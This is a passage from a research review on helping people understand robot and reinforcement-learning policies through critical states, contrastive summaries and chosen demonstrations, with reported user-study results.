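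The researchers expected the realistic alternatives to teach people more, but the group that saw the smallest changes did better. The two groups found the feedback similarly useful and understandable. Closer alternatives therefore improved performance without making people feel they understood less, which counts against the first half of the claim. However, the study scored players by the number of aliens they ended up with, which does not show whether they had learned where the model's output changes.

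Gates and colleagues cite an experiment by Warren, Byrne and Keane, also about drink-driving limits, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of an AI system slightly more than causal explanations did.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people. They improved more at making decisions independently when an AI's explanations contrasted its choice with an alternative than when the explanations supported only its own choice. However, the experiment tested skill at the task, which can improve without people getting better at predicting the AI.

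Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture as baseball, and measured their confidence. Some participants also saw the four pictures most similar to it according to the classifier's own features. The researchers chose the images so that these neighbours often belonged to the other category. In the final round, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for those who did not. However, they were slightly less confident over the last two rounds, at 4.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.89.

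This pattern fits the claim, but near misses probably did not cause it. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so people could have scored 14 by always expecting it to be right. The neighbours also helped most when they belonged to the category the classifier was about to choose. People's predictions got worse when most neighbours came from the other category, as near misses would.

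## Showing people the situations a robot treats as critical

Huang and colleagues choose examples by how much the robot's action matters, whereas near-miss methods choose them by how closely they resemble one another. A self-driving car on an empty motorway can speed up a little or drift slightly without consequence, but it has to slow down at once when the vehicle in front brakes hard. They call a situation like the second a critical state. They propose showing people what a robot does in its critical states before those people decide whether to use it or when to take over.

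In her doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang (2019) explains why showing people a few critical states might be enough to convey a whole policy. Seeing what a neural network does in one situation barely constrains what it might do in others, so in principle the robot would have to demonstrate its behaviour in every situation. But in most tasks, any of several actions will do most of the time. People who see the critical states, and are told that the robot has no strong preference in situations unlike them, therefore know roughly the whole policy. This works only if the situations that seem similar to people are also similar in the network's internal representation. Huang assumes that they largely are, but people watching the robot cannot see that representation.

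### Two definitions

One definition uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If one action has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a chosen threshold.

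The other definition uses action values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Suppose the four actions available in one state have values of 10, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 3, so the gap between the highest value and the average is 7. In a second state, the values are 10, 9.5, 9.5 and 9, so the average is 9.5 and the gap is only 0.5. With a threshold of 2, only the first state is critical.

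The definitions agree if the robot picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q. The robot then takes the best action 99.97 percent of the time in the first state and 39 percent of the time in the second. But ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, however little the choice matters. Its entropy is zero everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task.

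Even so, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. If a simulator caps steering commands, for example, a policy can choose at random among commands beyond the cap and still turn the wheel by the same amount each time.

### Critical states and boundaries

A critical state is one where the robot's choice of action matters to the outcome, while a boundary is where a small change in the situation changes which action the robot chooses. A boundary can be far from any critical state, because where action values change gradually, choosing the wrong action near the boundary makes almost no difference to the outcome.

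The vacuum at the ledge is an example of this. Under its point scheme, the gap between the best and the average value at a ledge d centimetres deep is |3 − d|. That is 0.1 for the ledges of 2.9 and 3.1 cm, 3 for a flat floor and 15 for the 18 cm staircase. A program that picked the two most critical of these four would show the owner the staircase and the floor, the same pair that did not correct the belief in a 10 cm limit.

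Critical states and boundaries coincide when the consequences change abruptly. If the vacuum tipped over on any ledge deeper than 3 cm and lost another 100 points, the gap at 3.1 cm would be about 50. They also coincide when two actions tie for best and the rest are disastrous. A car heading for an obstacle might do equally well by swerving left or right, and crash if it does anything else. If its four actions are worth 10, 10, 0 and 0, the gap is 5, and a slight shift in the obstacle's position would change which way the car swerves.

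Huang's thesis gives an example of behaviour changing sharply at a critical state. A robot on a grid can move only up or right. One goal is worth 10 points and another is worth 1. In just one square, moving right puts the 10-point goal permanently out of reach. The robot strongly prefers to move up from that square and has no comparable preference in any other.

A robot's supervisor also needs to know a different boundary, between situations the robot can handle and those it can't. Huang and colleagues examine this boundary in both of their user studies. They assume that the supervisor knows the task well enough to judge for herself what is critical, and can compare her judgment with the robot's. The robot may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a harmless situation as critical, or fail to treat a dangerous one as critical.

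They imagine a car that treats red lights, pedestrians on a crossing and empty crossings as situations where it must stop. One passenger might refuse to ride in it, because stopping for an empty crossing is wrong. Another might accept the ride but watch for people crossing elsewhere, since none of the car's critical states included them. The second passenger has to notice an omission, which is harder than spotting a mistake.

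### Errors in Pong

The first study used Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Huang and colleagues divided 72 people into six groups. One group learned only that the policy won 95 percent of its games. Each of the others saw a different set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, one included a wrong action, and two included states that were not really critical, which was more obvious in one set than in the other.

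Participants then rated the robot and said whether they would take control in each of six positions. They had judged the same positions beforehand and agreed that only two were critical.

The wrong action had a large effect. Compared with people who saw the correct set, people who saw the wrong action trusted the robot less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and spurious critical states did not significantly change any of these ratings. People in those groups took control somewhat more often in the two critical positions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

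The correct set showed the robot acting properly in states like both of the critical positions, but almost half of the people who saw it still took control in one that the robot could handle. However, they tended to intervene less than people who had only been told the win rate.

With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects. Huang and colleagues also suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the robot the benefit of the doubt. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that critical states can stand for a whole policy, because that argument depends on people drawing conclusions from what the robot leaves out.

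### Two driving policies

For the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. The better policy had 10,000 rounds of training and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one had 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640. Their crash rates were similar, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled.

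The researchers chose what to show by running each policy for 10,000 time steps and keeping the most critical 10 percent of states. They grouped these into ten clusters of similar states and took the most critical state from each, so that people would not see ten versions of the same event. Two of the worse policy's critical states were spurious, and its set overall showed easier driving.

Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw the policies' critical states, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw what each policy did in random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

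Only the critical-state group was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their ratings of trust and willingness to deploy also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01), a question only they could answer.

This is evidence that critical states help people tell a better policy from a worse one. It is weaker evidence that people learned where the worse policy fails, because participants did not have to predict how the car would steer, and the significant result pools all seven critical situations, including some that the worse policy could handle. Greater wariness of that policy in every situation could have produced the same result.

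Seeing critical states also made people more trusting overall. Across the seven situations, people who had seen critical states were less inclined to take control from either policy than people in the other two groups. This does not fit the simple idea that seeing revealing examples makes people less confident. However, trust is not the same as felt understanding, and the researchers did not ask people how well they thought they understood the car. More trust is also not always an improvement, since one of these policies failed in simple traffic.

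### Highlights of a game

Amir and Amir (2018) independently developed a similar algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, in their paper *HIGHLIGHTS*. It measures a state's importance by the gap between the best and worst action values, plays many games, and keeps the clips surrounding the most important states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups the algorithm with critical states as a way of summarising a policy, and notes that the frames before and after each important state give viewers context.

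A later version of the algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best values instead. The choice of measure affects which states people see:

| Values of four actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 10, 9.5, 9.5, 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |

Best minus worst gives a high score to any state with one terrible action, even if no sensible player would consider that action, a weakness Amir and Amir acknowledge. Best minus second best avoids this problem, but it scores zero whenever two actions tie for best, so it excludes the swerving car at the point where its choice changes.

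Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three programs that played Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better player. Each summary contained five clips, either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, picked at random or taken from the start of play.

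The odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips and 12 times as high as with opening clips. The opening clips misled people who compared the best player with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early.

HIGHLIGHTS had its clearest advantage over random clips when people compared the programs trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they were no more confident in that choice. In a second experiment, 48 people again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips and again reported no more confidence. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it omits.

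The second experiment also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version that avoids repetition. In this version, a new clip can replace only the most similar clip already in the summary, and only if the new clip is more important. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people choose between the two weakest players, and many of them mentioned a clip in which the weaker one got caught. It also made people more confident, but no more accurate, when they compared the best player with the worst.

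These experiments support the idea that revealing examples improve judgement, but provide little evidence that they feel worse. Confidence followed no consistent pattern. In the first experiment, people were significantly more confident with random clips in one comparison and with HIGHLIGHTS in another. They also rated HIGHLIGHTS more helpful than random clips, and the difference was significant for the best player. But people chose between players and did not predict moves, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy near a boundary.

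### Where two policies disagree

If two competent players do the same thing in their most important states, separate highlights of each make them look alike. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore look for states where the players would act differently. Their algorithm follows one player and checks at every step what the other would do. When their actions differ, it lets each player continue separately for several steps. It then keeps the cases where the players end up in states of very different value, and shows both paths on the same screen.

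The result is a contrastive pair that holds the situation fixed and varies the policy. Suppose one vacuum crosses ledges up to 3 cm deep and another crosses them up to 10 cm. They behave differently only on ledges between those depths, which is exactly where the owner's belief was wrong. A program that could model the owner's belief as a policy could search for situations where the robot would act differently from it, which is close to how some researchers choose demonstrations. But ranking those situations by their consequences would favour ledges near 10 cm over the ones just over 3 cm that show the robot's own limit.

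Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two players of Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. People who saw disagreements between the players did significantly better in all three comparisons than people who saw separate highlights of each player. Many in the highlights group thought the best player was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

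In a second study, 45 people used both kinds of summary to judge which of two simulated drivers showed more of a trait such as keeping its distance from other cars. People did significantly better with disagreements for one pair of drivers but not for the other. That advantage was partly luck, because the highlights of one driver showed it only in the bottom lane.

The kind of summary did not significantly affect people's confidence or satisfaction in either study. In the Frogger study, contrasts improved performance without making people feel worse about what they had learned. Most people in the driving study found both kinds of summary equally useful. Among the rest, more people found the disagreements helpful than the highlights, though more found the highlights pleasing.

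### Searching for a chosen behaviour

All these methods rank states by value, so they can miss boundaries where little is at stake. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searches directly for inputs that produce a chosen level of confidence. Given an image classifier, for example, it can look for images that are likely to occur and that lie on the boundary between two labels, such as those the classifier would label a corgi or a loaf of bread with equal confidence.

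Examples near a classifier's decision boundary are rare in ordinary test data. Among 10,000 handwritten digits, the researchers found only 12 that the classifier rated about equally likely to be either of two digits, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Bayes-TrEx generated ambiguous examples for 38 pairs, but it rarely succeeded when the images had to be sharp and realistic, because few such images were ambiguous to the classifier. A boundary example may therefore be one that people would almost never meet.

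*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to robots. A tester names a behaviour, such as swerving, and the program samples situations that are likely to occur and likely to produce it. If a car will drive only in New York, its tester learns more from a slight swerve around a pedestrian than from a violent swerve at 60 miles an hour around a farm animal.

With RoCUS, the researchers found that a navigation program trained on demonstrations mostly passed obstacles on the left, although nothing in its design favoured that side. They also examined a robot arm that often failed to reach targets under a table divider. When they sampled its most successful attempts, all the targets were on the left. They then made the arm keep further from the divider, and it succeeded on both sides. The samples helped the designers find and fix this limit, but nobody else used them. Neither the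 Bayes-TrEx paper nor the RoCUS paper reports a user study, so it is unclear from them how other people would feel about such examples or what they would learn.

### Clips against written summaries

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people. A language model wrote the text, which described how simulated players found a key and unlocked a door. Participants watched two minutes of a player's ordinary behaviour, then rated both kinds of summary for qualities such as clarity, completeness and usefulness. They rated the text higher on every quality, and about three quarters preferred it for understanding the player's overall behaviour.

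Participants then saw one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three players. They did about equally well with text and clips, and better than guessing with both. For one of the three questions, people with text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Some participants explained that they had to interpret the clips themselves, while the text already included an interpretation.

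At least for this task, people can find a set of important moments much less clear than a description and still learn as much from it. That fits the first half of the claim better than the earlier HIGHLIGHTS results do. But the study changed both the medium and the content, and it did not compare important moments with ordinary ones. The matching task was also coarse, since one of the players acted at random.

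In a finer test, people would have to find the point where behaviour changes. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked 13 graduate students to work out which event triggered simulated drivers to switch from one policy to another, in one case from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. Someone could recognise both styles of driving, and so pass a matching test, without knowing what makes the car switch.

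## Demonstrations chosen to contradict what the learner expects

The methods for finding critical states rank situations only by the robot's values, so everyone sees the same clips regardless of what they already believe. Lee and colleagues (2022) instead wrote a program that works out what a person may currently expect the robot to do, then picks demonstrations in which it does something else. They tested people's predictions at three levels of difficulty and also collected ratings, so their study is relevant to both halves of the claim about near misses and contrasts.

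### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning works out which reward functions would explain the behaviour it observes. Engineers have used the inverse method to let robots learn people's goals, and it can also model a person learning from a robot. The model assumes that the person knows how the robot can move and which features affect the reward, but not the weight each feature carries. It also assumes that a person who has learned the correct weights can work out the robot's path in a new place.

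Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot on a grid. It loses 3 points for each patch of mud it crosses and 1 point for each step, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. In one demonstration, it takes two extra steps to get round a patch of mud. A viewer can learn from this only by comparing it with the counterfactual of driving straight through. If the robot picks the best path, the detour must score at least as well, so crossing the mud must lose at least as many points as taking two steps.

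In general, a demonstration and a counterfactual give the constraint

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

where μ counts how often each feature occurs along a path. The detour has one patch of mud fewer than the direct path and two steps more, so −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. With w_step at −1, w_mud must be −2 or lower.

A viewer who knows only this may think that mud is far worse than it is, and expect the robot to take a four-step detour as well. In the next demonstration, there are two patches of mud and a four-step detour, and the robot drives straight on. Its direct path can cross only one of the patches, because crossing both would lose 6 points, while the detour would lose 4. Crossing one loses 3, a point less than the detour. The constraint is now w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0, so a patch of mud is at most as bad as four steps. But the scene is easy to misread, and a viewer who thought the robot had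 crossed both patches would conclude that each is at most as bad as two steps.

These demonstrations work like the pair of ledges in the vacuum example. They show that the penalty for crossing a patch of mud is between two and four steps, and the true penalty is three. On a grid without diagonal moves, every detour adds an even number of steps, so no demonstrations with a single patch could narrow the range further. Anyone who thinks the penalty is between two and four steps will correctly predict every choice between one patch and a detour, but may be wrong when there is more mud. For example, the robot takes an eight-step detour to avoid three patches, but someone who thinks the penalty is 2.5 steps per patch will expect it to drive through.

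The constraints also measure how much a learner still doesn't know. Doubling every weight leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, so the researchers scale each set of weights to a length of 1. With three features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each constraint removes everything on one side of a plane through the sphere's centre. A learner who assumes only that each step carries a penalty has half the surface left. The two-step detour cuts this to 7.4 percent, and the refusal of the four-step detour cuts it to 3.5 percent. The remaining area is a thin strip because neither demonstration gives any information about recharging.

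### Learners who infer approximately

An ideal learner would rule out every set of weights under which the robot's path was not the best available. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) doubted that people can do this, because the best path often looks much like a slightly worse one. They simulated a self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle, and found that an ideal learner could identify the car's weights from a single example.

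They also modelled learners who discard a set of weights only if it predicts a path clearly different from the one they saw. In the version that worked best, the difference is the average distance between the two paths,

d = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(θ) − s_t‖

where s_t is the car's state at time t, s_t(θ) is its state on the best path under weights θ, and T is the number of time steps. The learner keeps θ if d is below a threshold and discards it otherwise.

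The researchers chose examples to suit each kind of learner and showed them to 161 people. Participants then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new traffic situations. They rated their confidence in each answer, gaining that many points if they were right and losing that many if they were wrong. Examples chosen for the best approximate learner led to higher scores than the single example chosen for an ideal learner (p = 0.025). In a follow-up, these examples did not lead to significantly higher scores than eight random examples (p = 0.23). Across the sets, the number of examples was almost unrelated to performance.

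Seeing both of the car's options mattered more. To change lanes near another vehicle, the car either speeds up and merges in front or slows down and merges behind. When the right answer was the option they hadn't seen, people who had seen only one did worse than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car always did what they had seen. When Huang and colleagues added examples until every option appeared, people did significantly better than with random examples (p = 0.049). Showing people only one side of a boundary can therefore do harm. The score combined accuracy and confidence, so the study can't show whether people who predicted better also felt less sure.

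Huang and colleagues published a longer version in 2019. Lee and colleagues' main criticism of the method is that it draws a set of candidate weights at the start and never replaces them. If few of the candidates are close to the robot's real weights, the program has little information for choosing later examples.

### Informative demonstrations that people found uninformative

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested whether the demonstrations that would teach an ideal learner the most also teach people the most. In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations for each of three tasks and then drew the robot's path in new settings. One group saw the demonstrations that would leave an ideal learner with the least uncertainty, and the others saw demonstrations with medium or low information.

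The group with the most informative demonstrations drew 61 percent of paths correctly, compared with 65 percent for the medium group and 67 percent for the low group. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the more information the demonstrations contained, the less informative people found them (a correlation of −0.28, p = 0.04). This supports the idea that revealing examples feel less helpful, but the study did not find the expected improvement in prediction.

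A second experiment, with 108 people, came closer to testing contrastive pairs. Some participants saw uncluttered demonstrations in which each scene looked as much as possible like the one before, so a single added patch of mud might be the only visible reason for a change in the robot's route. Others saw cluttered scenes that differed as much as possible from one to the next. On hard tests, people who saw the matched scenes got 45 percent of paths right, compared with 31 percent for the others (p < 0.001). Matching made no difference on easier tests. People who saw the matched scenes also reported more mental effort and puzzlement.

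That is close to the pattern the claim predicts, and puzzlement is more closely related than effort to how well people feel they understand. But some of the puzzlement probably came from how the researchers ran the experiment. Participants could not watch a demonstration again, and some mistook two similar scenes for the same one. One wrote that they had seen the same distance to the goal twice with different outcomes. They had missed the difference that was supposed to explain the robot's behaviour, as an owner might miss a 2 mm difference between ledges. The questions were also vague. One participant said they rated effort high because it was hard to remember that the robot could quit at any time.

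The experiment also changed clutter and similarity together, so either could have caused the improvement. In a later analysis in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) found that the improvement came largely from one of the three tasks.

### Working out what the learner expects

Lee and colleagues came to suspect that their measure of information compared demonstrations with the wrong counterfactuals. The standard method changes one action on the robot's path and then has the robot take the best path from there. This produces alternatives that nobody would expect, such as a path that avoids mud at first and drives through it later, which is not the best path under any weights. It can also leave out a four-step detour that a person who overestimates the penalty for mud would expect. The measure can therefore overestimate or underestimate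 how informative a demonstration is to a person.

For the 2022 study, they took the counterfactuals from beliefs that the learner might hold:

1. The program starts with a range of weights that the learner may believe. In the study, this was every set of weights in which steps cost something.
2. It samples a number of beliefs from that range.
3. For every demonstration the robot could give, it works out the path that each sampled belief predicts. If the prediction differs from the robot's real path, the difference yields a constraint.
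4. It shows the demonstration whose constraints shrink the range by the largest factor.
5. It removes the weights that the demonstration rules out, samples new beliefs from what is left, and repeats the process until no demonstration would shrink the range further.

If every belief the learner might hold already predicts the robot's path, a demonstration yields no constraints and there is no reason to show it. Suppose the owner might believe the vacuum's limit is anything from 0 to 50 cm, and the program can show the flat floor, the 18 cm staircase, or the ledges of 2.9 and 3.1 cm. The program shows the 3.1 cm ledge first because it rules out the most limits, then the 2.9 cm ledge, which rules out most of the rest. These two ledges are the contrastive pair, whereas a ranking by critical states would pick the staircase and the floor.

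However, it cannot check whether the owner drew the right conclusion. It chooses the next demonstration on the assumption that people fully learn every constraint.

The researchers also tried introducing features gradually. For the delivery robot, the program first used only demonstrations about mud and steps, then only those about recharging and steps, and finally combined all three features. It needs at least two features at a time because a weight has meaning only relative to another weight.

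### What counts as a hard test

Lee and colleagues used the same sampled beliefs to rate how hard their tests were. They counted a test as hard if few of the beliefs gave the right answer. For these ratings, they assumed that learners had worked out whether each feature was good or bad but knew nothing about how much it mattered.

Hard tests are often near a boundary, but the vacuum shows how the two can come apart. Suppose again that the owner might believe in any limit from 0 to 50 cm, with all of them equally likely:

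| Depth of ledge | Distance from the 3 cm limit | Beliefs that predict correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 cm | 0.1 cm | 94% |
| 3.1 cm | 0.1 cm | 6% |
| 10 cm | 7 cm | 20% |
| 40 cm | 37 cm | 80% |

The ledges of 2.9 and 3.1 cm are equally close to the boundary, but one is the easiest test in the table and the other is the hardest. The 10 cm ledge is far from the boundary but still fairly hard. A test is hard when the robot does something that most plausible beliefs do not predict. A better score on hard tests is therefore good evidence that people have corrected a likely mistake, but only indirect evidence that they know where the robot's behaviour changes.

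The grading matched people's performance. People were also less confident on harder tests (a correlation of −0.36), so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

### Gains on hard tests and losses on easy ones

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212. Everyone learned the delivery task and two others. In one, the robot crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties. In the other, it could reduce the penalty for each step by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. Abstract shapes replaced the mud, battery and other objects so that people could not rely on common sense. Participants knew the features but not their weights. They watched five to seven demonstrations of each task, which they could replay, and then drew the robot's path in six new settings.

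The researchers divided people into four equal groups. Two groups saw demonstrations chosen by the new method, and the other two saw those chosen by the 2021 method. In each pair, only one group learned about the features gradually.

People shown demonstrations chosen to contradict their likely expectations drew 44 percent of paths correctly on hard tests, compared with 37 percent for other participants (p = 0.048). On easy tests they did worse, at 83 percent compared with 90 percent (p = 0.002). The method had no significant effect overall. People who learned with it reported more mental effort (p = 0.03) and replayed demonstrations slightly more often. Ratings of how informative the demonstrations were did not differ significantly (p = 0.08).

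The four groups separately look rather different:

| Demonstrations chosen by | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median effort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's likely expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |
| Learner's likely expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |

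Only the group that saw unexpected demonstrations without a gradual introduction did worse on easy tests. The group that saw them with a gradual introduction did as well on easy tests as any other, and had the highest score on hard tests, though the differences between the four groups on hard tests were not significant. Unexpected demonstrations therefore need not make people do worse on easy tests. The group that did worse was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave it less informative demonstrations for two of the tasks. The program would otherwise have finished teaching this group in fewer demonstrations, and the researchers wanted to keep the numbers equal.

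These results only partly support the claim. The gain on hard tests fits the second half. The higher effort ratings do not establish the first half, because effort is not the same as felt understanding. The informativeness ratings are a closer measure of felt understanding, but they showed no reliable difference. The researchers report how people's confidence varied with the difficulty of the test, but not how it varied with the choice of demonstrations.

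Lee's later analysis makes it harder to conclude that better predictions came with more effort. The gain on hard tests was significant only in the skateboard task, where people who saw unexpected demonstrations scored 49 percent and the others scored 27 percent. The loss on easy tests was also confined to that task, at 59 percent compared with 77 percent. The increase in perceived effort, however, was significant only in the tiles task.

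The study also did not compare near misses with ordinary examples. All four sets of demonstrations would have left an ideal learner with equally little uncertainty, and the 2021 method always ended with its most informative demonstrations, which are close to the points where the robot's choice changes. Everyone therefore saw examples near those points. The groups differed in the demonstrations leading up to them, so the study may understate the effect of such examples.

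Imitation could explain part of the gain. Few sets of weights would produce the robot's path in a very informative demonstration, which would also make that path a hard test. People who saw such demonstrations may have recognised similar hard tests and copied the paths they remembered, without having a more accurate idea of the weights. In the 2021 experiments, two coders sorted 47 comments that participants had made about how they were learning. One coder judged that 25 described weighing up rewards and seven described imitation, while the other counted 27 and nine. The rest were unclear. The tutorials had explained that a path's score depended on its features, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards.

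### Testing people as they learn

Lee and colleagues thought their program had probably moved on from the early lessons too quickly for some people. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore added tests between lessons and used the answers to decide what to show next. (Narayan later added wrong paths to this curriculum.)

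Suppose a learner has seen the delivery robot take the two-step detour but not the four-step one. The program then tests the learner on the robot's path in a new layout, and the learner draws a four-step detour around one patch of mud. This implies that the learner thinks the robot treats crossing mud as worse than taking four steps. The program shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at the same mistake, and sets a further test. If the learner fails again, the program keeps setting tests and correcting the answers until the learner gets one right.

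The program can no longer assume that people learn each lesson perfectly, so it represents the learner as a large set of possible beliefs, each with a probability. After each demonstration or answer, beliefs that fit the new constraint keep their full weight. The program multiplies the weight of any belief x that conflicts with the constraint by e^(κμ·x), where μ is the direction perpendicular to the constraint's plane, pointing towards the beliefs that fit, and κ sets how much people learn from each example. The researchers set κ to 2, so a belief just on the wrong side of the plane loses almost no weight, and the belief furthest from it keeps about 14 percent.

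The researchers analysed results from 204 people in three groups of 68. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answers. The third used the complete system, which gave extra demonstrations and repeated tests after mistakes. Everyone learned the delivery task and a revised skateboard task. The researchers matched the groups on the typical number of demonstrations and tests, which was 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard.

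Average regret was 43 percent lower with the complete system than with demonstrations alone (0.24 versus 0.42, p = 0.027). The group that had tests and corrections but no extra help averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Each step in that task reduces the reward by about 0.72 points, so even people who saw only demonstrations lost less than one step's worth of reward on an average test.

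The researchers found no significant differences when they marked each path simply as right or wrong. The complete system seems to have made people's mistakes smaller but not clearly less frequent. Lower regret also doesn't show that people learned exactly where the robot's choice changes.

The type of teaching did not significantly affect how well people felt they understood (p = 0.41) or how helpful they rated each demonstration or test. Regret therefore improved without a detectable fall in felt understanding. People reported a worse experience in one case, the skateboard task, where those who took tests but got no extra help found learning more frustrating, confusing or taxing than those who saw only demonstrations. On the combined scale, where higher is better, the test group rated it 2.64 out of 5 and the demonstration-only group 3.21. Several in the test group said they wanted more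 demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

Being wrong repeatedly can be discouraging, even with help. One person who had the complete system wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." But all three groups saw demonstrations chosen to contradict their likely expectations, so the study measured the effect of testing people and adapting to their answers, not whether unexpected demonstrations feel worse than ordinary ones.

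### Telling people the weights

If the demonstrations are meant to convey the reward weights, a robot could state them instead. Lee compared the 68 people who had used the complete teaching system with 68 who saw the weights as numbers and a bar chart, and 68 who had both. The numbers stayed on the screen during the tests, so nobody had to remember them.

| What people received | Felt understanding, from 1 to 5 | Average regret | Regret in delivery task | Regret in skateboard task |
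|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 4.21 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Demonstrations and tests | 3.65 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Both | 4.19 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

People who had only the weights rated their understanding of the robot higher than people who had learned from demonstrations and tests did, but their predictions were much worse. The gap was widest in the skateboard task. To predict the robot's path there, people have to add the penalties for the steps to the skateboard to the smaller penalties for the steps from there to the goal, then compare the total with the other routes, and small differences decide the outcome. Yet people who had only the weights rated their understanding of this task at 4.28, slightly above their rating for the easier delivery task.

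The result undermines the approach's assumption that people who know a robot's weights can work out what it will do. Demonstrations may help partly because they show the results of calculations that people can't easily do themselves. If so, the range of weights a learner still considers possible doesn't fully measure what they have left to learn.

It also clearly shows people's ratings of their own understanding moving in the opposite direction from their test results. But it compared numerical weights with a course of demonstrations and tests, and did not compare ordinary examples with contrasting ones. People also rated their understanding before the final tests, when those who had learned from demonstrations had usually got some practice tests wrong and those given only the weights had not yet tried to predict anything. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from having made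 mistakes.

People who had the weights as well as the demonstrations and tests felt almost as sure of their understanding as those who had only the weights. Compared with those who had only the demonstrations and tests, they predicted about as well and found the skateboard task about as frustrating, confusing and taxing.

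## Asking people to correct wrong robot behaviour

In Lee and colleagues' demonstrations, the robot always took its best path. A viewer who saw it drive around a patch of mud had to imagine it driving straight through to learn anything about the penalty for crossing mud. In her Carnegie Mellon thesis, Narayan showed people the wrong path and asked them to correct it. She took the idea from mathematics teaching, where pupils are given an "erroneous example", a worked solution with a mistake that they explain and correct.

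### Correcting another pupil's decimals

Many children who have recently learned decimals think that a longer decimal is always larger, so they put 0.625 above 0.82. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) built computer lessons around common misconceptions like this one and tried them on 208 middle school pupils. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional pupil's errors. The other group solved equivalent problems and got feedback on their answers.

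The groups scored about the same on a test straight after the lessons. A week later, the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. They were also better at judging which of their own answers were right, but they were less satisfied with the lessons. This resembles the pattern that the claim about near misses predicts, although being satisfied with a lesson is not the same as feeling that one understands it.

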